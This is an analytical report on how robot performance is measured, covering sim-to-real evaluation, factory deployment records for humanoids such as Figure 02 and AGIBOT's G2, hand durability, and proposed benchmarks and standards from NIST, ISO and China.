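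Simulated success can be lower than real success. In *DREAM* (2026), which compared three policies on two tasks, it was mostly 7 to 14 points lower, though simulation again ranked the policies correctly. Simulation underestimated real success by much more on X2Real's glasses task. Hickok's suggestion to treat simulated success as an upper bound on real success therefore fits the SO-101 results but would be unsafe as a general rule.

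Limited evidence suggests that simulation can rank policies in the same order as physical tests. *LocoManiLab* (2026) found the same overall order for three policies on a simulated and a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, but the orders would match by chance one time in six, and the policies' relative strengths on individual tasks differed between simulation and reality. In RoboDojo, the simulated and real rankings matched only partly. Careful modelling of the scene seems to help. Hickok cites a study in which the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90 with purpose-built objects and scenes, and 0.51 with a default reconstruction.

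Safety may be harder to predict than success. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies on a simulated and a physical Franka arm under four matched conditions, with 30 attempts per policy per condition on each arm. Across the 12 combinations of policy and condition, the correlation between simulated and real rates of safety violations was 0.09, close to zero. Some unsafe behaviors did appear in both settings, such as one policy knocking over an object before opening a drawer. An official could use simulation to look for such hazards, but would need physical trials to learn how often they occur.

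### Why one simulated score is 89% and another 12%

Simulated scores also depend heavily on the tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists a best success rate of 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K. RLBench's standard set has 18 short tasks, such as stacking items or operating a simple mechanism. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 household activities, chosen from surveys of what people want robots to do. The 12.4% comes from a 2025 contest that used 50 of them. These activities require robots to move around a simulated house and complete many steps in order. People controlling the robot took an average of 6.6 minutes per activity.

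Both tests are simulated, so differences between simulated and real physics can't explain the gap. The robots and control methods also differed, but the length of the activities is probably a large part of the reason. If a robot succeeded at each step 89.4% of the time, and the steps were independent, its chance of completing 19 in a row would be

0.894¹⁹ ≈ 0.12

The 12.4% is already out of date. In the 2026 contest, which had 100 activities and tighter time limits, the second-placed entry completed 41.2% of its attempts, more than triple the previous year's figure (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*). The organisers measured this on hidden test layouts, as the rules required for the top entries (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026). Another entry, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), achieved 41.4% on the 50 activities from 2025, using the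 public layouts, so success did not rise simply because the activities were easier.

Results still varied widely between activities. The second of these entries cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts but never cleaned a patio. When tidying a bathroom, it met 70% of the goals on average but completed the task in only two of ten attempts.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) isolates the effect of control more clearly by matching starting conditions on five BEHAVIOR activities. The π0.5 policy completed 7 of 100 attempts, while a system in which an AI agent directs lower-level policies completed 37. The better score may take much longer to achieve. He and colleagues cite a system built on GPT-6 Astra that completed 37% of the 100 activities in the 2026 contest, but averaged more than 400 minutes per activity for preparation and execution combined.

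X Square Robot points out that BEHAVIOR-1K does not tie its simulated scores to real performance, so it is unclear what any of these scores would be in a physical house. A buyer can take the rise from 12% to 41% as evidence of better control, but has no basis for expecting a physical robot to complete 41% of the same chores.

### When adding hands made walking harder

Simulation also makes it easy to add joints to a robot. In *HumanoidBench*, Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached two complex human-like hands to a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid and trained it to walk by trial and error. It learned much worse than the same robot without hands, even though walking doesn't require hands.

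With the hands, the policy had to choose 61 joint commands at each moment instead of 19. To test whether the extra commands were the problem, the researchers kept the hands attached, with the same mass and sensor readings, but fixed their 42 commands at zero. The robot then learned significantly faster, so most of the harm came from the extra commands rather than the hands' weight.

In this test, a robot with more joints did worse at a basic task. Trial and error becomes harder with more commands because there are far more combinations to explore. If each command had only three options (forwards, backwards or no movement), 19 commands would allow 3¹⁹, or about a billion, combinations, and 61 commands would allow about 10²⁹.

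The result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have other ways to train complex hands. Pei writes that since 2024 developers have been shifting from training hands on single tasks by trial and error to training general policies on large collections of human movement. Such a policy can start from useful finger movements instead of finding them by random trial.

Developers also split control into layers. In HumanoidBench, an early test of this approach, Sferrazza and colleagues first trained a policy to reach for any given point, using a simplified robot without hands. They then trained another policy to choose the points. This worked very well for pushing a box, but the robot still struggled to lift a package. Pei describes newer systems that put a fast layer for handling contact beneath the main policy.

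These methods address the cause that HumanoidBench identified, but they need suitable data for the extra joints, which is slow to collect by teleoperation.

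## Factory and warehouse records: which robots are doing paid work

Robots with very different bodies now work in factories and warehouses, but each one with a published record does a narrow job in a setting that changes little. At the start of 2026, the most reliable were mostly specialised machines, such as a fixed arm that moves goods on and off shelves. Since then, one human-shaped robot has reportedly been as reliable on a factory line. Nearly all of these records come from the companies that make or use the robots.

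| Robot | Body | Job | Reported volume | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | Box unloader that staff move into place | Unloading cartons from containers | – | Over 99% (interviews) |
| Vulcan | Fixed arm | Picking and storing goods | – | Over 99% (interviews) |
| CATL's robots | Humanoid | Plugging connectors into battery packs | – | 99% (company) |
| Figure 02 | Walking humanoid | Loading sheet metal for welding | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | – |
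| G2 | Semi-humanoid | Loading tablet computers into testers | 64,828 tasks in six days | 99.99% (company) |
| Aitu's robots | Humanoid | Separating pieces of fabric | – | 97% (company) |
| Digit | Walking humanoid | Moving storage bins | 100,000 bins | – |

### The pattern in February 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed five industrial tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*, judging each by the robot that did it best. Only one task had reached production deployment, which they define as commercial use with proven economic value. That task was picking up items of varying weight and fragility and putting them somewhere else. Their examples of robots doing it were Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch.

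Vulcan moves goods in and out of storage pods at close to human speed, and can adjust its grip for a book or a bag of sweets. But the arm has a very limited range of movement, works in an area without people, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. It costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000.

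Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. They based this on interviews with roboticists, not on Amazon's or Boston Dynamics' records. A robot that handles 300 items an hour would fail three times an hour at 99%, but only about once every three hours at 99.9%. The figure also depends on how the roboticists counted items that Vulcan passed to a person. If a robot passed on 5% of items and succeeded with 99.9% of the rest, its success rate would be 99.9% if the passed items were left out, or about 95% if they counted as failures.

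Humanoids had weaker records in February. In a one-hour demonstration, one of Figure's robots sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but it was about four times slower than an average worker. A robot that runs for 20 hours a day can be 2.5 times slower than a person and still do as much as that person does in eight hours, but a robot four times slower would fall short.

The exception was the Chinese battery maker CATL, which used humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claimed 99% reliability at human speed. This is harder than moving boxes because the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag. Still, Rivière and Denain concluded that a humanoid was rarely the best body for industrial work.

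### Why this does not show that simple bodies are better

Stretch's record covers only the job its engineers designed it for. Nobody has published its success rate at storing bags of sweets or loading a welding fixture, and the rate would probably be close to zero.

Suppose a warehouse has ten jobs. A specialised machine succeeds 99.9% of the time at one of them and can't do the other nine, while a humanoid succeeds 90% of the time at all ten. If customers pay only for robots that succeed at least 99% of the time, only the specialised machine will have a commercial record, even though its average success rate across all ten jobs is about 10%, compared with the humanoid's 90%.

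A warehouse owner can keep the shelves, containers and lighting the same every day, which would also make the work easier for a robot of any shape. To find out whether the simpler body was responsible, somebody would have to give both robots the same job in the same place and compare their costs and failures.

The records are still useful to a buyer with one fixed job, but much less useful to a buyer whose jobs change from month to month. If a specialised machine already does the fixed job reliably, it is a sensible first choice, and Rivière and Denain expect purpose-built automation to outperform a robot trained for a single task.

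### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure's second humanoid did one job at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them within 5 mm of the right position on a fixture, for conventional robot arms to weld. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours of running time over 11 months. BMW's own account, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, also gives 30,000 cars but a period of ten months.

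Figure set three targets for the robot:

- **Time:** a full cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading.
- **Accuracy:** all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift.
- **Interventions:** no shift in which a person had to pause or reset the robot.

Assembly Magazine pointed out that Figure did not publish how well the robot met its targets. Torka writes that the project showed humanoids can do precise, repeatable work safely, but gives no success or intervention rate.

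The published totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, so the average running time per cycle was

1,250 × 3,600 / 30,000 = 150 seconds

This is well above the 84-second target, but it doesn't prove that the robot was too slow, because the 1,250 hours may include practice, stoppages and time spent waiting for the production line. Figure could settle the question by publishing the typical cycle time and the share of each shift the robot spent waiting.

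The accuracy and intervention targets also need separate results. The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, with about 240 cycles per shift if one robot did all the work. At 99% accuracy, two or three of those cycles would go wrong, so the robot could complete a shift without interventions only if it corrected those mistakes itself.

The project was smaller, at least early on, than the number of cars suggests. According to Fortune (2025), a BMW spokesperson said that until March 2025 a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours. A single robot then began doing the same limited task during production. A month earlier, Adcock had described a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW.

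BMW has since brought in Figure 03 for a harder job called sequencing. The robot has to take unsorted parts from large containers and put them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes this as a first demonstration and gives no performance data. Figure argues that fixed automation or a six-axis arm could not do the job, because the robot has to step around and pull a heavy cart. That is a plausible reason to want a more complex body, although Figure has an interest in making the argument. A more relevant comparison would be with an arm on a wheeled base, which can also move around.

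### AGIBOT's G2 on a tablet line

Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reported on 24 July that a Chinese robot called the G2 had completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, a much-quoted figure that it attributed to the company. The run was at least three months old by then. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) had given the same number in April for AGIBOT's G2 at a factory in Nanchang, where the contract manufacturer Longcheer makes tablets. Xinhua names the developer as PIABOT Robotics instead of AGIBOT.

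The G2 takes a tablet from a conveyor, places it in a test fixture and sorts it by the test result. The error-free run is strong evidence that the robot can do this job, but it is also consistent with a long-run failure rate of about 0.1%.

AGIBOT itself was more cautious about longer operation. In April, AGIBOT (2026) reported a success rate of "over 99%", more than 140 hours of cumulative operation, and less than 4% of time lost to stoppages. The Financial Daily gives a rate above 99.5% for a livestreamed run of more than eight hours. These claims could all be true, but the differences between them would matter a great deal to a factory. At the 310 tablets an hour AGIBOT reports, a 99% success rate would mean about three failures an hour.

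It is also unclear how much work one robot did. AGIBOT reports that each operation takes 19 to 20 seconds, which allows at most about 190 operations an hour. But the 2,283 tasks average 285 an hour, and AGIBOT's figure for tablets is even higher. These figures are consistent only if the robot handles more than one tablet per operation or the totals cover more than one robot. A factory manager would need to know which is true before deciding how many robots to buy.

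In June, AGIBOT ran a longer public test, livestreaming the robots at work for six days. AGIBOT (2026) reported 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies six or seven failures. The line produced 17,625 tablets in that time, or nearly four tasks per tablet. If every failure affected a different tablet, about 99.96% of the tablets had no failures.

Eight robots took part, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Over AGIBOT's 64 hours of operation, the line produced about 275 tablets an hour, slightly fewer than the 310 reported in April. Because the June robots shared several stages of the work, output per robot is hard to work out from the line's total, and the lower rate doesn't show that the robots had become slower.

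*China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes problems that AGIBOT's announcement left out. Early in the livestream, one robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked, and a person had to step in. The robot moved to another station and resumed work about two minutes later. Since December, engineers had fixed about 60 other problems, including sensor errors that made robots collide and mismatched communication protocols that lost commands. Many of these problems arose in the connection between the robot and the factory, so a more detailed robot specification sheet would not have revealed them.

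### What has changed since February

The G2's record weakens the pattern that Rivière and Denain found. A robot with a human-like upper body now does commercial work, and its reported success rate is as high as their estimate for specialised warehouse machines. Humanoids have also worked in public for longer than the one-hour demonstration that Rivière and Denain assessed. Zhang mentions a 200-hour livestream of Figure's robots sorting packages.

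The jobs, however, are still narrow. CnTechPost reports that retraining the G2 takes no more than four hours when the production line changes to another product. Moving the robot to a different job is a much larger change than switching it to another model of tablet. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that every new application still needs training by engineers, and the original installation took four months.

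Accounts of the G2's speed also differ somewhat. The Financial Daily describes its output as equal to two human workstations. Two months later, Li told Zhang that matching people's pace with very high reliability was "the key problem we still need to solve." He may have been thinking of other jobs in the factory, and the tablet result may not apply to those.

Other humanoids remain at the trial stage. *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (eWeek) describes a robot that practised fitting nuts, sorting console panels and folding boxes in Xiaomi's car factory. According to the article, humanoids still have far to go before they can work alongside conventional machinery at scale.

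### Seat belts, fabric and storage bins

A G2 robot also loads aluminium seat-belt parts into a machine that cuts threads in them. Xinhua reports that the robot takes "as little as" 12.9 seconds per part, compared with 18 for a worker. At that speed, it would process about 40% more parts per hour than the worker. Seven months earlier, China Daily's *Ningbo robots ready to join production line* (2025) had reported a best time of 12 seconds. Best times are a poor guide to a day's output, and neither report gives an average, a failure rate or the time lost to stoppages.

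The Chinese company Aitu has a harder problem, because fabric is soft and slippery. In production trials at garment factories, its robots separate pieces of fabric and position them for sewing. Aitu reports that they separate the pieces successfully 97% of the time and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. If the second figure covers only pieces that the robot separated, the share of attempts that end in acceptable sewing is

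0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.95

A worker would then have to deal with about 50 problems in every 1,000 pieces. Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, but the payback time depends on how long each problem takes to fix, which Xinhua's report does not include. The 97% figure applies only to one type of product and one type of fabric. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said the robots could not yet run a whole production process without people.

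Agility Robotics' Digit is a two-legged humanoid that moves plastic storage bins called totes. It has moved more than 100,000 of them for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. New Market Pitch sells market research, and its report is weaker evidence than a record from GXO would be. The total also means little without the number of robots and the hours they worked. One robot moving a tote every minute would reach 100,000 in about 1,670 hours, but so would ten robots taking ten minutes per tote. The total doesn't show how often a person had to pick up a dropped tote, either.

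A paid contract is useful evidence because a customer has more reason than a maker to notice poor work. But a company may pay for a robot partly to learn about the technology or attract publicity. A renewed or larger contract would be more convincing, particularly if the customer explained what the robot had saved.

### AGIBOT's measure of productive work

In October, AGIBOT (2026) proposed a way to measure how much work its robots do. The unit is called a Worken, from "work" and "token", and 胡's *给机器人算"绩效"* (2026) gives the formula:

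Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output ratio

Active robots are those at work, not those in storage. Autonomous hours exclude time when the robot depends on a person. The output ratio compares the robot's output with a benchmark, which Koetsier (2026), in *World's Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot*, describes as roughly what an average person would accomplish. One Worken is therefore about an hour of human work. If ten robots each work alone for eight hours at half a person's pace, they produce

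10 × 8 × 0.5 = 40 Worken

Records of paid work are a better guide to useful work than a joint count or the number of robots sold, because they don't count idle robots. AGIBOT's co-founder Peng Zhihui has said that producing more robots does not automatically mean more productive work. The company had built 20,000 robots by September. In June, it expected to deliver more than 1,000 by the end of the year for factories, warehouses and commercial services, according to Zhang.

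The formula has a serious gap, though, because it does not subtract the work of the people who look after the robots. At a theme park in Zhuhai, AGIBOT began with one staff member per robot and later reached one for every three. In the example above, one staff member for every three robots would require about 27 hours of staff time to produce 40 hours' worth of work, a net gain of about 13 hours. AGIBOT's target of ten robots per person would raise the net gain to 32 hours, but the Worken total would still be 40.

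The output ratio is also easy to adjust. A factory can count how many tablets a person loads in an hour, but comparing a robot's performance at a theme park with a person's is much less straightforward. AGIBOT's largest reported total, 33,480 Worken, comes from 300 robots at the Zhuhai park, or about 112 each. 胡 doesn't report the output ratio behind that total or the period it covers. AGIBOT has so far used the measure only internally, but it hopes to charge customers by the Worken eventually.

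### How long a hand lasts

A robot that works well for a week may still be a bad purchase if its hands wear out in a month. The cycle ratings and daily grasps that Pei reports, mentioned earlier, give these numbers of working days before a hand reaches its rating, if one cycle is one grasp:

| Rated cycles | 8,000 grasps a day | 10,000 grasps a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 38 days | 30 days |
| 500,000 | 63 days | 50 days |
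| 1,000,000 | 125 days | 100 days |

The last row is there because Pei argues that industrial use will require hands that last about a million cycles. A hand would reach a million cycles in only three or four months of continuous warehouse work.

The rating may come from a test with an empty hand or a light object, so these figures do not predict when a hand will fail.

Wear on a robot's hands could be a significant cost. The Wuji Hand sells for about $16,000, and its maker claims it lasts more than 300,000 cycles. If it lasted 300,000, each grasp would cost about 5 cents in wear, or roughly $480 a day at 9,000 grasps. If it lasted a million, wear would cost about $144 a day. Tripling the hand's life would therefore save the buyer far more than a modest discount.

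Load can greatly affect these figures. Citing unnamed integrators, the companies that install robots for customers, Pei writes that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object. At 8,000 grasps per 20-hour day, 50 grasps would take less than eight minutes. But Pei doesn't identify the hands or say how many the integrators tested, so buyers can't assume 50 is typical. The object may also have been too heavy for the hands. AGIBOT's OmniHand 2025, for example, has a maximum load of 2 kg, so breaking one with a 5 kg object would be misuse rather than ordinary wear.

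Still, a hand could plausibly survive 300,000 light cycles but very few heavy ones. Engineers commonly estimate that the life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of the load. By that rule, a bearing that lasted 300,000 cycles with a 0.5 kg object would last 300 with a 5 kg one. Tendons, gears and motors fail in other ways, so the rule can't predict the life of a whole hand, but it shows why a cycle rating without a load is almost useless.

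Some hands have much shorter published tests. Pei reports that the ORCA hand, the one in the locked-joint experiment, ran for 10,000 consecutive cycles without failing. That is a good result for a research hand but equals only about a day of warehouse work.

A cycle rating for the fingers also doesn't cover failures elsewhere in the arm. Figure reported that the most common point of hardware failure at BMW was the forearm, where three degrees of freedom had to fit into a tight space that was difficult to cool. Even if one hand had picked up all 90,000 parts the robot handled, it would have been well below a rating of 300,000 cycles.

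For its Figure 03 robot, Figure removed a circuit board that relayed signals to the wrist and cables that moved as the wrist turned. Each wrist motor now communicates directly with the main computer. This could make the robot considerably more reliable without changing its number of joints, payload or speed. Figure described the earlier robot's hardware failures as "minimal" but did not publish the number of failures or how long repairs took, so outsiders can't yet measure any improvement.

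## NIST's proposed test for humanoid robots

Factory and warehouse records are hard to compare because each robot did a different job, and the maker or customer usually counted the results. A shared physical test would have different robots do the same tasks. In April 2026, NIST proposed one for humanoids, called the Baseline Performance Benchmark. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published any results or named any participating manufacturers.

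NIST argues that nobody has compared humanoids rigorously since the DARPA contest. Aaron Prather, who directs the robotics program at the standards organisation ASTM International, wrote that humanoid makers have attracted billions in investment, but there is "still no agreed-upon way to measure" what their robots can do (quoted in The Robot Report, *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots*, 2026).

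### Stairs, knobs and doorways

NIST wants a compact apparatus, with tasks that come mostly from its existing test methods. They represent the least that a buyer should expect from a commercial humanoid, whether it works in a factory, a home or a hospital. RoboHorizon's *NIST Unveils New Benchmark to See if Humanoid Robots Are Actually Useful* (2026), a news report, gives these examples:

| Ability | Example tasks | What they would probably demand |
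|---|---|---|
| Moving around | Stairs, ramps | Balance and accurate foot placement |
| Handling objects | Turning knobs, using tools | A suitable grip and control of force |
| Both together | Carrying a storage bin through a doorway | Balance under load, and room for the bin's width |
| Reasoning | Planning a task with several steps | Choosing the right order |

NIST also plans tasks that involve handling objects in confined spaces, where a robot has to keep track of its whole body. NIST is still asking manufacturers whether these are the right tasks, so the list could change.

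### Who runs the test, and who controls the robot

NIST plans to build a limited number of apparatuses and give them to participating US manufacturers and regional test centres. A manufacturer could run the tests itself or have its robot tested at NIST or one of the centres.

The proposed test is meant to produce measurable results, but its written description doesn't specify a scoring formula, the number of attempts or whether people may control the robots remotely. Allowing remote control could change the results completely, since RoboDojo's operators completed tasks that the policies almost always failed.

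Related contests suggest that NIST may allow remote control in its test. RoboCup's *Deadline approaching for IROS 2026 Legged Robot Challenges (LRC)* names NIST as a main organiser of a contest open to both remotely operated and autonomous robots. Saidi (2026), in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*, also lists a Loco-Manipulation Challenge, for robots that move around while handling objects. A humanoid robotics conference in California is due to host it on 6–9 December. According to Humanoid Guide's *IEEE Humanoids 2026 puts factory labor at center of agenda*, 10 to 15 teams are expected, with points for remote-controlled work and a reward for autonomy.

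That contest covers similar abilities, but its scores would count as benchmark results only if the organisers used NIST's apparatus and rules. A single total that combined human and software control would repeat a problem from the DARPA finals, because a good operator could earn the same points as good software.

Letting manufacturers test their own robots creates another problem. Suppose a robot completes the whole course in half of its runs. If its maker makes five runs and submits the best, the chance of having a perfect run to submit is

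1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

NIST could prevent this by requiring manufacturers to register every run in advance. It plans to combine the results to show the state of the art, under agreements that protect manufacturers' intellectual property. If it published only combined figures, a buyer might learn that 70% of robots climbed the stairs but not which ones.

### What 0.1 mm repeatability means

Industrial arms have had standard performance tests for decades. The best known is ISO 9283, which many makers cite when they publish an arm's repeatability.

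In its main position test, an arm carries its rated load to five programmed points and repeats the cycle 30 times, while an instrument measures where it stops. Accuracy is the distance between a programmed point and the average stopping position. Repeatability describes how tightly the stops cluster around that average:

repeatability = l̄ + 3s

where l̄ is the stops' mean distance from their average position and s is the standard deviation of those distances. If l̄ is 0.04 mm and s is 0.02 mm, the repeatability is 0.10 mm. The same arm could have an accuracy of 1.2 mm, because it misses the programmed point by almost the same amount every time.

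This suits an arm that repeats one movement, such as a weld. An engineer can guide the arm to the right place and store that position, which removes most of the constant error. The factory then has to hold each new part in the same place.

With an unfamiliar object, the robot has to find the place itself. Suppose its vision software misjudges a mug's position by 5 mm. If the errors are independent, the combined error is about

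√(5² + 1.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 5.1 mm

Perfect repeatability would reduce this by about 0.001 mm. ISO 9283 also does not test whether the robot can recognise the mug, choose where to hold it or detect it slipping.

### China's minimum success rates

China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, come closer to measuring ability. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they call for a one-armed grasp to succeed at least 90% of the time with rigid objects and 85% with fragile or easily deformed ones. They also recommend that robots doing heavy work be able to move at least 15 kg.

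E Lei, who handles standards at X-Humanoid, the maker of the Tiangong robots, describes the figures as a minimum. That seems right, because a robot that failed one grasp in ten would be too unreliable for most warehouses. The success rate also depends on which objects the testers choose, but a minimum rate is still more useful to a buyer than a minimum number of joints.

One of the six standards describes a shared simulation platform for testing. Testers would need to check its scores on physical robots, because simulated success rates are often wrong.

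iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reported in September on a new international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

### Safety standards

The main safety standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished. It will cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Cutting the power usually stops a fixed arm, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody. Saidi lists the standard as a working draft in June, and Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German engineering research institute, does not expect it until 2028. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, examines what future standards should cover on risks, classification, stability and interaction with people.

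Meanwhile, testers can borrow from existing standards for industrial robots, such as ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, to help judge whether contact with a person is acceptable. Fraunhofer IPA tested a Unitree G1 with the sensors used in industrial robot tests and found that a collision could produce more than 500 N, far above the permitted pain thresholds.

Meeting a safety standard is not evidence of ability. A robot that never moved could satisfy a limit on collision force, and one that exceeded the limit might still be excellent at folding towels. Safety rules can also reduce how much work a robot gets done. China's standards recommend that robots move at no more than 0.5 m/s near people, a quarter of R-noid's top speed of 2 m/s. Slowing to that speed would cut R-noid's kinetic energy by a factor of 16, but each trip across a room would take about four times as long.

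### ManipulationNet's registered trials

ManipulationNet, a worldwide test of object handling that two NIST researchers helped to develop, guards better against selective reporting. Laboratories use standard objects with whatever robot they choose (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, *ManipulationNet*, 2026). The test's software registers each trial before the robot starts and limits how many trials a team can make in a given period. The team must show a one-time code on camera, and its computer sends digital fingerprints of randomly chosen video frames during the trial. If anyone edits the video later, the fingerprints will no longer match.

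In the paper, central judges apply the same rules to every entry. By June, when NIST's *Spotlight* (2026) invited researchers to take part, an AI system was producing the scores and experts were checking them.

One task is to put steel pegs of five shapes into holes in a clear acrylic board. The gap between peg and hole ranges from 3 mm down to 0.02 mm. An arm with 0.1 mm repeatability is precise enough for the loosest holes, but the robot still has to find them in a transparent board. For the tightest holes, the arm isn't precise enough even if the robot knows exactly where the hole is, so the robot has to guide the peg in by touch or let it shift when it meets the edge.

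Other tasks include routing a cable, following written instructions and clearing objects from a crowded table. The clearing task has separate measures for objects removed, successful grasps and time. For example, a robot that removes all five objects in ten grasp attempts has cleared 100% of them with a grasp success rate of 50%.

ManipulationNet's short tasks each isolate one skill, which makes failures easier to explain. NIST's bin-and-doorway task is closer to a real job, but a failure could be due to balance, grip or route planning. ManipulationNet doesn't test walking. Its first results came from methods tailored to each task, so they don't show that one robot with one policy could do them all.

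### Fraunhofer's test of the Unitree G1

Manufacturers and buyers can commission Fraunhofer IPA's benchmark, which covers basic and complex abilities, cleanroom use, safety, cybersecurity and energy use. The basic tests measure walking speed, grip force and load, giving independent figures that can replace the manufacturer's.

The G1's battery lasted 2 hours 49 minutes while the robot stood still and 1 hour 49 minutes, about 35% less, when it alternated between standing and walking. These figures would help a buyer plan charging. Researchers also found a Bluetooth flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker take complete control of the robot. The published summary includes no success rate for handling objects, so it is more useful for judging whether the G1 is safe and practical to run than for judging which jobs it can do.

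Fraunhofer IPA names the G1's software version, which matters because an update can change the results. In an earlier European project, Thibault tested one humanoid with two control methods and found that speed and efficiency traded off against placement accuracy (*Humanoid Robotic Manipulation Benchmarking and Bimanual Manipulation Workspace Analysis*).

### Training for a known test

The 15 tasks that Benjie Holson proposed in 2025 show how quickly a developer can prepare for a published test. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, from robotsandstartups, reports that Physical Intelligence trained its existing policy further on the tasks it attempted, using under nine hours of new data for most of them. The company used cameras and two-jaw grippers to solve the tasks that Holson had expected to need force feedback or hands with many fingers.

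This was good evidence that simple hardware could do those tasks, but much weaker evidence about unannounced tasks, since the robot might need another nine hours of data for each new one.

NIST's test could be even easier to train for, because the agency plans to publish 3D models of the apparatus and wants developers to train on them. A maker could train its robot on the exact knobs and doorway thousands of times in simulation. That training could be useful, but a buyer's building will have different doors, bins and lighting. Such changes could make the robot perform much worse, as in RoboDojo.

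ManipulationNet reduces this problem by sending some instructions only when the trial begins. A team may know it will have to route a cable, for example, but not which path the cable must follow. The peg board stays the same, so teams can still train on it. NIST could keep some knobs and tools secret, then report scores for familiar and unfamiliar items separately. The difference would show how much a robot relied on practice with the apparatus.

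### What a pass would tell a buyer

A test of minimum ability is better at ruling robots out than at identifying good ones. Suppose 40 of 100 humanoids could do a buyer's varied warehouse work, and 38 of those 40 pass the test, along with 36 of the other 60. Then 24 of the 26 robots that fail could not do the work, but only 38 of the 74 that pass could.

| Test result | Robots | Suitable for the work | Share suitable |
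|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 74 | 38 | 51% |
| Fail | 26 | 2 | 8% |

In an invented example, passing the test raises the chance that a robot is suitable for a job from 40% to only 51%, while failing lowers it to 8%. Failing is likely to change the estimate more than passing whenever the test is easy compared with the job.

Even a failure may not matter to some buyers. R-noid, which has wheels, would presumably fail on stairs but could still suit a buyer who needs orders packed on a flat floor. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), a separate planning guide from Fraunhofer, rates each ability from 0 to 4 and compares it with the level a particular job requires, so excellent walking can't make up for poor force sensing. NIST's results would be most useful if they were also reported separately for each task.

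Comparisons between test sites also need some caution, because a gap of a few points could come from lighting or floor grip. Running the same reference robot at each site would help to reveal such differences. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, quotes the view that a robot set-up can't be copied exactly and that absolute scores are therefore "meaningless". This seems too strong for a test with identical apparatus, particularly when one robot completes every task and another none.

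NIST acknowledges, in its work on assembly tests, that results from any one task board can't fully describe a robot system's performance. Its humanoid test would still provide evidence that is now lacking. Makers would pay little to take part, since NIST would supply the apparatus, and they could repeat the test after every software update. If a test centre ran it, the results would also be independent of the maker, unlike nearly all the factory records.

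NIST has some experience making tests that buyers use. Saidi reports that NIST's work on emergency-response robots has informed several purchasing decisions by other agencies, worth more than $300 million in total. This is NIST's own account, and it doesn't show whether the agencies bought better robots as a result.

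## Choosing a robot by trial: the measurements to require

A company that needs a robot now can't wait for NIST's results, and its doors, bins and products will differ from those in any public test. It can learn more by giving two or three robots some of its real work for a few days. The most informative measurements are usually the number of good results per hour and the number of times a person has to help, which specification sheets don't list.

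### An invented purchase

Suppose a small warehouse is choosing between two robots to pack orders. The numbers here are invented. Robot A has the better specification sheet, with stronger arms, more joints in its hands and a higher top speed. It takes 60 seconds per attempt and packs 95% of orders correctly. Robot B takes 75 seconds and packs 99.5% correctly. Whenever either robot fails, work stops for five minutes while someone clears up and restarts it.

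The average time per attempt has to include a share of those stoppages:

Robot A: 60 + 0.05 × 300 = 75 seconds

Robot B: 75 + 0.005 × 300 = 76.5 seconds

Dividing the 3,600 seconds in an hour by these times gives the attempts per hour. Multiplying the attempts by the success and failure rates gives the rest of the table.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per hour | 48 | 47.1 |
| Orders packed correctly per hour | 45.6 | 46.8 |
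| Interventions per hour | 2.4 | 0.24 |

Although each attempt takes 25% longer, Robot B packs slightly more orders and needs help a tenth as often. Over an eight-hour shift, staff would have to help Robot A about 19 times and Robot B about twice. If each visit took the full five minutes, they would spend 96 minutes helping A and 9 helping B.

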